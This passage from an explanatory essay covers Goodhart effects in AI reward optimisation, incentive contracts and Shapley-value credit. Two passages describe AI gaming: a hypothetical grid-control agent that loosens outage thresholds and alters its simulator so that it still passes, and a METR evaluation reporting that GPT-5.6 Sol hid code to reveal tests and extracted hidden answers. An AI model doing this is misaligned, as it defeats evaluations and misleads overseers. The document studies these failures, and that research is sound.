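Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's answers earn a reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A reward above a million then has a probability of $10^{-18}$. A new model could raise this to $10^{-5}$ and leave its other answers alone. That would add at least 10 to its average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed, the same change would produce a divergence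 of about 5 million nats. With the heavy-tailed reward, a model could reach any average reward with arbitrarily small divergence by producing answers with rarer and larger rewards. If the true value of answers is light-tailed, a model this close to the original can be at most slightly more useful.

This part of the argument doesn't assume that error and true value are independent. But it shows only that such models exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training without a cap on the divergence would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence, since a system at the cap can most easily gain reward by exploiting errors more severely.

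For selection by a threshold on $M$, they do assume that the error and $G$ are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and $G$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected $G$ returns to its original average as the threshold rises, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result. If the error is light-tailed in their somewhat stricter sense and $G$ has no upper limit, the expected $G$ grows without limit.

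That second result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true value, $G$. In a variation on one of their examples, let $G$ be standard normal, and let scores be exact except for mediocre projects (those with $G$ between −1 and 1), whose scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. No score is biased and no tail is heavy, but almost all of the highest scores belong to mediocre projects, so stricter selection can never raise the expected value of the selected projects much above 1.

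Kwa and colleagues also looked at two open reward models. The rewards seemed roughly normally distributed in most of their samples, though one set of random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that would fool the larger model. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have taken about 13 nats and added almost nothing to the average reward. This suggests that these reward models are light-tailed, but a stronger search might have found text that fooled the model more. Experiments on similar models had already found that optimising against them did harm, which should not happen if their errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

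### Experiments with reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran those experiments in 2022 for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

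They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

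where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the formula puts the gold score back where it started, so all the benefit of optimising has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty did no better than stopping the training early, although this finding may depend on the experiment's settings. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain a gold score that falls, so either the noise had another form or other kinds of Goodhart effect contributed.

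The experiment used the judgement of a larger "gold" model as the truth. The falling curve therefore shows that a small model's judgement diverges from a larger one's under optimization pressure, but doesn't directly show that people would have liked the answers less. If the proxy had learned a flaw from the gold model, the experiment would not have counted it as a failure. The language models were also from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train no separate reward model, but it too used an AI judge, GPT-4, in place of people.

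More recent work asks how far the available data allow a developer to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $C$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, then the gain in true reward within a divergence of $K$ is at most

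$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pC)\}}$$

The comparison data impose a limit because $C$ comparisons can involve at most $2C$ different answers, and the developer can do no better than pick the best relevant one. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this part of the limit by only about 10 per cent if $p = 1$, and justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

In their experiments, the gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log C}$, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log C$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the exact shape is weaker than that for sharply diminishing returns. They have not yet tested the law with human judgements.

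Their proof also uses a proxy that can't do harm on average, however hard the developer optimises it. This proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so it already includes the shrinkage that the funder must apply to its top score. Past the limit, optimising it further brings neither gain nor loss. In practice, developers fit a neural network to the comparisons, and nothing ensures that its scores equal this expectation.

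Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They regard the strong regime as the plausible default because the conditions for a milder outcome are narrow. Gao and colleagues did predict their curves well beyond the data they had used to derive them, but only because they could look up the gold score. A developer who can measure the true goal on a sample, even at some expense, can watch for the point where performance on it starts to fall, while a developer without such a sample has only the proxy score, which keeps rising.

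### Fixed objectives and limited capability

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of an agent that optimises its proxy perfectly. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

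The formal result assumes that the proxy depends only on outcomes, that the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. An agent that knows nothing and acts roughly at random does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. A capable agent with an arbitrary objective would do far worse, because it would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $\tau$, which lies between the values these two agents would produce.

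They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, and unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. Avoiding catastrophe then requires the proxy to carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}} \left[ \tau \log_2 \frac{\tau}{b} + (1-\tau) \log_2 \frac{1-\tau}{1-b} \right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here $b$ is slightly above the value achieved with an arbitrary objective, and $p_{\max}$ is the agent's chance of bringing about a given outcome if it tries, for whichever outcome is easiest. A small $p_{\max}$ raises the requirement because the designer must, in effect, supply a long list of acceptable alternatives in case the agent can't reach the first ones.

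Whether this bound is prohibitive depends on the parameters. With $\tau = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and a $p_{\max}$ of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But identifying *some* safe outcome takes far fewer bits than describing one in full, unless safe outcomes are extremely rare.

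Independence is also a strong assumption, since it means the agent learns nothing about other blackouts from learning that one is bad. The paper relaxes it by letting the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but argues that the requirement stays enormous because an agent that can't reach one outcome probably can't reach similar ones either.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. The agent now starts from the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from them. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to some degree, does better than no optimisation. The only substantive condition is that some of those starting policies may turn out better than others, so that even a little information about which to favour is useful. This fits the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The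 result doesn't show that every imperfect proxy has a useful range, or where that range ends.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

A test of a commercial model shows how much a score can depend on errors at the top of the scale. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

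METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Both are examples of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the intended task.

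| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Discarding the suspect attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do those tasks honestly. METR adds that its prompts and the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats.

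METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of rival models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

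## Paying one agent on an incomplete measure

Choosing the best of 100 finished projects leaves the projects as they were, but paying people by a score changes what they do.

Economists study this as a relation between a *principal*, who pays, and an *agent*, who does the work. For a long time, their standard model treated the work as a single quantity, effort, and the principal wanted more of it. Bonuses in that model can expose the agent to too much risk, but they can't direct effort to the wrong things. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) admits to some embarrassment that the model could not represent the problem named in the title of Steven Kerr's well-known 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

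### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent with several tasks instead of a single effort. One example is the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

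The opponents are right under certain conditions, which Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate with a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a job done with none of these is worthless. An hour on one task tires the builder as much as an hour on another. The builder also likes a certain amount of work and will put in, say, eight hours a day for a fixed wage.

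On a fixed wage, the builder has no preference about how to divide the eight hours, so the owner can ask for a sensible balance of speed and care. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care and takes no more effort, so the builder spends every hour on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

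A real builder would hardly abandon all care for a tiny bonus. The result is so stark because the two tasks compete perfectly for the builder's time. When they compete only in part, and leaving risk aside, the best bonus rate on the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

For a teacher, $B_1$ is the value of a little more work on basic skills, which the test measures, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more work on creative thinking, which it doesn't. The fraction, which comes from the teacher's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. If $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 2$ and the fraction is 0.3, the best rate is 0.4. With the same $B_1$ and $B_2$, a fraction above 0.5 gives a negative rate, which means charging the teacher for good scores. The teacher could then easily produce bad ones, so the school does best to pay nothing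 for scores. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, the fraction is negative and the rate should exceed $B_1$.

Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly warn that when people split their time between their own projects and a team's, rewarding the individual projects draws attention away from the team. This problem is separate from how the team should share its joint output.

### Work that only raises the measure

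An agent can also do things that raise only the measure. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on something other than the principal's goal generally falls short of the ideal, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons presents a simple version of the model that omits risk and assumes that doing more of one action doesn't make the other harder.

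The agent chooses two actions, $a = (a_1, a_2)$. Their true value to the principal is $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$, and the measured output is $g \cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$. Effort costs the agent $|a|^2/2 = (a_1^2 + a_2^2)/2$, so each further unit of an action costs more than the last. The principal pays a salary plus a bonus of $b$ per unit of measured output.

One more unit of action $i$ earns the agent $b g_i$ and costs $a_i$. The agent therefore stops where the two are equal, which gives $a = bg$. The true value is then $b\,(f \cdot g)$ and the cost of effort $b^2|g|^2/2$, so the net value for the two parties together is

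$$V(b) = b\,(f \cdot g) - \frac{b^2|g|^2}{2}$$

This is highest at

$$b^{*} = \frac{f \cdot g}{|g|^2}$$

The salary doesn't appear because it only moves money from one party to the other.

Suppose the foundation employs one tutor, who can teach reading or drill pupils on likely test questions. Teaching adds one unit of true value and one unit of measured output. Drilling adds two units of measured output but no true value. Then $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 2)$, so the best bonus rate is $f \cdot g / |g|^2 = 1/5 = 0.2$.

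| Bonus rate | Teaching | Drilling | Measured output | True value | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

If the foundation could pay for teaching directly, the tutor would do one unit of it at a cost of 0.5, for a net value of 0.5. The best contract based on the test yields a net value of only 0.1, and any rate above 0.4 does net harm. A foundation that saw only the measured output would still think the last contract in the table was the best.

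The tutor drills twice as much as they teach at any bonus rate. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) follows Baker in measuring distortion by the angle $\theta$ between $f$ and $g$. The best contract achieves a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the ideal value, which is one fifth here. The best bonus rate can be low even without distortion. If the test gave ten points for each unit of teaching and none for drilling, the best rate would be 0.1 and the contract would achieve the full ideal value of 0.5.

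Noise in the measure lowers the best rate further if the agent dislikes risk. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's version, the rate becomes $f \cdot g/(|g|^2 + r\sigma^2)$, where $r$ is the agent's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of measured output. With $r\sigma^2 = 5$, the tutor's rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

Gibbons credits Baker with correcting the common mistake of judging a measure by its correlation with the goal. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet paying managers on earnings leads them to neglect work whose benefits come later. A foundation can make the same mistake in the tutoring example. Tutors on a flat salary have no reason to drill, so if some teach more than others, test results and reading will rise one for one. A foundation that set the rate at 1 because of this perfect correlation would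 lose 1.5.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) uses a similar two-action model to explain the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers, and measured their performance daily. As it tightened the sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about \$2.6 million, but it paid \$185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more. Thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned.

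### Weaker incentives

The simplest remedy is to pay less for the measure. In the example, the lower rate eliminates most of the drilling but also most of the teaching, since the tutor does 0.2 units of teaching instead of the ideal 1. To set the right rate, the foundation also has to know how much drilling the test rewards, and it may not be able to learn this before it starts paying.

If the foundation is unsure of the best rate, it should err on the low side. Half the best rate still gives three quarters of the possible gain, and a rate of zero loses only 0.1, but a rate that is too high can lose any amount. The foundation has another reason to keep the rate low if it can't reduce the tutor's salary when it adds a bonus. At a rate of 0.2, the tutor would collect a bonus of 0.2 for producing 0.2 of value, and the foundation would gain nothing. The foundation's gain would be highest at a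 rate of 0.1.

Employers seem to use weaker incentives where measurement is poor. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies by Krueger and by Brickley and Dark that compared company-owned and franchised stores in American fast-food chains. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, but also paid the store's costs. Managers of company-owned stores typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit, although the stores were otherwise very similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus would have little reason to do so.

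They find similar support in Anderson and Schmittlein's study of electronic components firms, many of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure one salesperson's sales. The need for specific training, which a rival theory emphasised, was not a significant predictor. Neither comparison is an experiment, since firms chose which stores to franchise and which districts to staff. The comparisons show that pay varies as the theory predicts, but not how much gaming the weaker incentives prevented.

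Strong incentives can work when the measure captures nearly the whole job. Gibbons cites Lazear's study of a firm that moved its car windscreen installers from salaries to pay per piece. Output rose because people worked harder and because the firm attracted and kept workers who did well under the new scheme. Gibbons adds that few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

Weakening the bonus also fails when the measure matters to the agent for other reasons. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores suggest talent and lead to higher pay later or to better classes. An employer can limit these career incentives by committing to a rigid promotion rule that ignores the misleading information, but will then sometimes promote the less able candidate. A fixed wage also has a limit, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder works without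 a bonus only because some work is pleasant.

They suggest dividing the tasks between people, so that incentives can be weakened on some tasks and kept strong on others. One teacher could teach basic skills for a bonus while another taught creative thinking on a fixed wage. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and it doesn't stop the teacher of basic skills from drilling students.

How a bonus is tied to results matters as well as its size. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. According to Gibbons, they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the firm. Any all-or-nothing bonus gives people a reason to do this, because the sale that reaches the target earns the whole bonus and later sales earn nothing more. A constant rate per sale removes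 the reason to move sales between periods, but a tutor paid at a constant rate will still drill students for the test.

### Additional measures

If the foundation can measure something else the tutor does, it can use that to cancel the reward for drilling. Suppose that it also has pupils read aloud to an examiner, and that teaching and drilling each raise this result by one unit. Both measures reward drilling. But if the foundation pays 2 per unit for reading aloud and deducts 1 per unit of the original test result, the combined reward is

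$$2 \times (1, 1) - (1, 2) = (1, 0)$$

The tutor now earns 1 for teaching and nothing for drilling, and the contract achieves the ideal 0.5. This is a more precise version of Campbell's hope that several imperfect indicators would work better together than any one alone.

The formula depends on knowing the exact effect of each action on each measure. It also adds noise. If the two results have independent errors of equal variance, the variance of the tutor's pay is five times what it would be with a rate of 1 on either result alone. The tutor may also find another way to raise the score, such as having pupils memorise passages for the examiner. Suppose this raises the reading-aloud result by one unit and does nothing else. Under the formula, memorising then earns twice as much as teaching, which is as bad as the original contract with a rate of 1. With these two measures, the foundation's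 best option is to drop the original test and pay one third per unit for reading aloud, for a net value of about 0.17.

When tasks compete for an agent's time, a poor measure of one task also limits what the principal can pay for the others. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who can spend time on sales or on the firm's reputation. When the two tasks compete perfectly for that time, the firm must reward both at the same rate, or the salesperson will neglect the one that pays less. Customer feedback is a noisy measure of reputation, so a high rate would expose the salesperson to too much risk. The firm therefore has to lower the rate on sales as well, even though it can count them exactly.

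Another possible measure is somebody's judgement. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) describes how firms judge executives on accounting figures instead of share prices to reduce risk. The firms find that this encourages short-term thinking, and may then add subjective assessment. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Gibbons explains that courts can't enforce a promise to reward work that a supervisor considers good. The arrangement therefore lasts only while the employer's reputation is worth more than the money it would save by withholding bonuses.

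### Audits

An audit lowers the return to gaming. If auditors detect and strike out half of the output that comes from drilling, $g$ changes from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 1)$. The best bonus rate then rises to 0.5 and the net value to 0.25, so the audit is worth having if it costs less than 0.15. It still doesn't justify paying the full rate of 1, at which the tutor would drill as much as they taught and the net value would be zero before paying the auditors.

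Audits work best when gaming leaves evidence. In Atlanta's public schools, test results showed extraordinary gains and losses within a single year. Holmström reports that an investigation found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools and identified 178 teachers and principals who had corrected pupils' answers. Courts convicted 11 teachers in 2015. Holmström thinks the wider debate about testing is less about such cheating than about teaching to the test, which an auditor can't detect from the answer sheets because the pupils wrote the answers themselves.

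Auditors also can't easily catch neglect when each instance looks harmless. Holmström suggests that pressure for results in BP's exploration business probably contributed to the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company could count successful exploration, but a short delay in repairing a backup system may have seemed to carry almost no risk.

### Hidden and randomised measures

Students who don't know which questions will come up have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument in 1830 for unpredictable civil service examinations, and researchers have since proposed more randomness in assessing English hospitals. The blockchain network Optimism has also concealed weights it uses to allocate funding. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when such uncertainty does more good than harm.

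In Ederer and colleagues' model, the principal needs two tasks done in reasonable balance. The agent finds one of them easier, and only the agent knows which. If the principal announces equal rates for both, the agent does only the easier task. A higher rate for the harder task would restore the balance if the principal knew which one it was. Offering two contracts and letting the agent choose doesn't help, because agents pick the one that pays more for the task they find easy. They prove that no menu of announced contracts with constant rates can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

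The principal can instead commit to a coin toss that decides which task earns the higher rate, and reveal the result only after the agent has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk will then do some of each task to limit the loss from an unfavorable toss. The principal has to pay higher wages to compensate the agent for the uncertainty. A contract that announced the rates in advance could always induce the same total effort with less risk, though with a worse balance between the tasks.

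The coin toss is therefore a mistake if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to do both, or if the principal doesn't much need both. It does better than any announced contract when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, when the agent is very risk-averse and the measures are accurate, or when the errors in the two measures are small or closely correlated.

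Both tasks in this model are valuable, which limits what the model implies about gaming. If the foundation tosses a coin to choose between the written test and reading aloud, and drilling raises both results, the tutor will drill either way. Drawing the questions at random from the whole syllabus is more promising, because drilling any particular question can then add less to the score, but this works only while the questions stay secret. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

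## Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value

A foundation that employs one tutor has to decide only how much to pay for the tutor's results. The three organisations in the school district produced their 100 extra passes together, so the foundation also has to divide the credit. Suppose nobody gamed the test and the foundation's table is right. In the table, training alone produces 30 extra passes, books alone produce none, and tutoring alone produces 40. Training with either books or tutoring produces 60, and books with tutoring produce 50.

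A contributor's *counterfactual impact* is the value with everyone present minus the value without that contributor. If $N$ is the set of all contributors, the counterfactual impact of contributor $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This is 100 − 50 = 50 for teacher training, and 100 − 60 = 40 each for books and tutoring. Machine learning researchers call the same quantity the leave-one-out value. The three impacts add up to 130, although only 100 more pupils passed.

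The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different measure in 1953. A contributor's *Shapley value* is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

| Order of arrival | Training | Books | Tutoring |
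|---|---|---|---|
| Training, books, tutoring | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Training, tutoring, books | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Books, training, tutoring | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Books, tutoring, training | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tutoring, training, books | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Tutoring, books, training | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **40** | **20** | **40** |

Each row adds up to 100, so the averages do too.

With many contributors it is quicker to go through groups than orders. What contributor $i$ adds depends only on which group $S$ is already there, and of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have exactly that group ahead of $i$. The Shapley value is therefore

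$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

With three contributors, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to what a contributor adds when neither of the others is present, 1/6 to what they add to each of the others alone, and 1/3 to what they add when both are present. The book supplier gets 0/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 40/3 = 20, as in the table.

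### The Banzhaf value and other semivalues

The *Banzhaf value* gives every group the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The book supplier's Banzhaf value is (0 + 30 + 10 + 40)/4 = 20, and the other two organisations get 40 each. These match the Shapley values only by coincidence. If all three organisations together had produced 112 extra passes, with the rest of the table unchanged, the Shapley values would be 24 for the book supplier and 44 for each of the others. The Banzhaf values would be 23 and 43, which would leave three passes uncredited.

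Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value are both *semivalues*, rules that average a contributor's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the group. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, showed that all semivalues have the same form. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 is drawn from some probability distribution, and each of the other contributors is then present with probability $t$, independently. The semivalue is the average amount that contributor $i$ adds to the resulting group.

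If $t$ is always 1, everyone else is certain to take part, and the semivalue is counterfactual impact. If $t$ is always one half, it is the Banzhaf value. If every $t$ is equally likely, it is the Shapley value. Choosing among the three therefore means choosing how likely the others would have been to take part. Dubey and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose credits always add up to the total.

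### What the axioms demand

Four requirements single out the Shapley value among all possible ways of dividing credit, including rules that don't average marginal contributions at all.

| Requirement | What it demands | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Two contributors who would add the same to every group get the same credit | Fairness |
| Null player | A contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing | Fairness |
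| Linearity | If two value functions are added together, so are the credits | Accounting |
| Budget balance | The credits add up to the total value | Accounting |

Linearity is the least obvious of these. Suppose the foundation keeps one table for girls' passes and another for boys'. Linearity requires that an organisation's credits in the two tables add up to its credit in the combined table, so splitting or merging the tables doesn't change anyone's total credit. Game theorists usually call budget balance "efficiency", though it has nothing to do with avoiding waste.

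None of the four requirements is really about incentives, because none covers what contributors can choose, how burdensome their effort is or what they know. The null player requirement comes closest, since it denies payment to an organisation that signs up but adds nothing to any group's results. And if the supplier raised the total from 100 to 112 passes by providing better books, it would get credit for only 4 of the 12 additional passes, while its partners would get 8.

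We can see why only one rule meets all four requirements by splitting the foundation's table into simple parts, each of which counts only if a particular group is complete. Training is worth 30 alone and tutoring 40. Training and books produce 30 more together than separately, books and tutoring produce 10 more, and training and tutoring produce 10 less, presumably because they partly duplicate each other. Nothing is left over for the three together, since 30 + 40 + 30 + 10 − 10 = 100.

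Within each part, the organisations outside the group are null players and get nothing. Those inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry and budget balance require them to share the amount equally. Linearity means that each organisation's total is the sum of its shares across the parts. Training gets 30 + 15 − 5 = 40, books get 15 + 5 = 20, and tutoring gets 40 + 5 − 5 = 40. Any value function can be split up in this way, so only one rule meets all the requirements.

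The entry on the *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists only three axioms. Its version of the efficiency axiom also covers null players, because it requires the credits within any group that accounts for all the value to add up to the total.

### Double counting and missing credit

Sempere (2019) tests both measures on two extreme cases in *Shapley values*, an online essay for people in the effective altruism movement. In the first, Alice and Bob each give \$1,000 to a project that costs \$2,000 and produces 15 units of value. If either withdrew, the project would produce nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and their impacts sum to 30, twice the project's value. The overcount grows with the number of people involved. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *The Shapley Value* that when everybody is essential, each person's marginal contribution is the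 whole value, so there isn't enough value to give everyone their marginal contribution.

The second case is the invention of calculus. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented it, and vice versa, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. If calculus is also worth 15 units, the two cases compare as follows.

| | One alone | Both together | Counterfactual impact of each | Sum of impacts | Shapley value of each |
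|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Either suffices | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

Dividing each impact by the number of contributors would correct the first case but not the second, where each impact is already zero. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people each publish a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first copy does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of it.

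Each of the counterfactual figures is correct. The project would have failed without Bob, and the world would have had calculus without Leibniz. The mistake is to add such figures together, as a reader might do by totaling the achievements in several charities' annual reports.

The Shapley value avoids this mistake, but it gives 7.5 in both rows of the table. A funder who saw only the Shapley values therefore couldn't tell whether losing one contributor would eliminate all of the impact or none of it.

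Most real cases lie between the two extremes. Contributors' counterfactual impacts add up to more than the total when each adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one, and to less than the total when each adds less. Sempere gives an example of each with two funders. In the first, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends \$1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add \$400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. In the second, AMF also spends \$1 million, but Britain's aid department, DFID, would have spent \$500,000 on the nets if AMF had not. DFID now spends that money on something half as valuable. The table gives values in millions of dollars' worth of nets.

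| | Total value | Counterfactual impacts | Sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF attracts Gates money | 1.4 | AMF 1.2, Gates 0.4 | 1.6 | AMF 1.1, Gates 0.3 |
| AMF displaces DFID money | 1.25 | AMF 0.75, DFID 0.25 | 1.0 | AMF 0.875, DFID 0.375 |

### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere argues from examples like these that people should measure their impact by Shapley values. The argument has five premises:

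1. The credits for a joint result should add up to the result.
2. Equivalent contributors should get equal credit.
3. Credit shouldn't depend on who acts first.
4. A contributor who would make no difference in any situation should get none.
5. Only the Shapley value meets these requirements.

Sempere's third premise is that the division of credit should not depend on who acted first, which rules out a kind of opportunism. Suppose a government builds vaccination clinics that people don't use, and a charity then sends out reminders. Without this premise, the charity could be given all the credit for the extra vaccinations, or the government could be given it if the charity had been ready first and had to wait for the clinics.

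But Sempere equates this premise with linearity, which is a different requirement. Any rule that uses only the value function, including counterfactual impact, ignores the order of arrival. The rule that rewards waiting pays each organisation for what it adds when it arrives. Sempere also says, incorrectly, that the fourth premise follows from the first three. Even with linearity in place of the third, dividing every total equally among all listed organisations satisfies budget balance, symmetry and linearity, but still pays an organisation that does nothing.

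With linearity added and the fourth premise kept, the argument is valid, and whether it succeeds depends almost entirely on the first premise, that credits have to add up (budget balance). Counterfactual impact, like every semivalue, satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player requirement, so somebody who prefers it need only reject the first premise. Dubey and colleagues think that budget balance is natural for dividing something fairly, but not for describing a player's prospects in a particular role. A foundation dividing a fixed sum needs credits to add up, as does anyone who wants to total a movement's achievements from its members' claims, but somebody who wants to know what would have happened without one charity does not. Whether people should also choose projects by Shapley value, as Sempere recommends, is a separate question.

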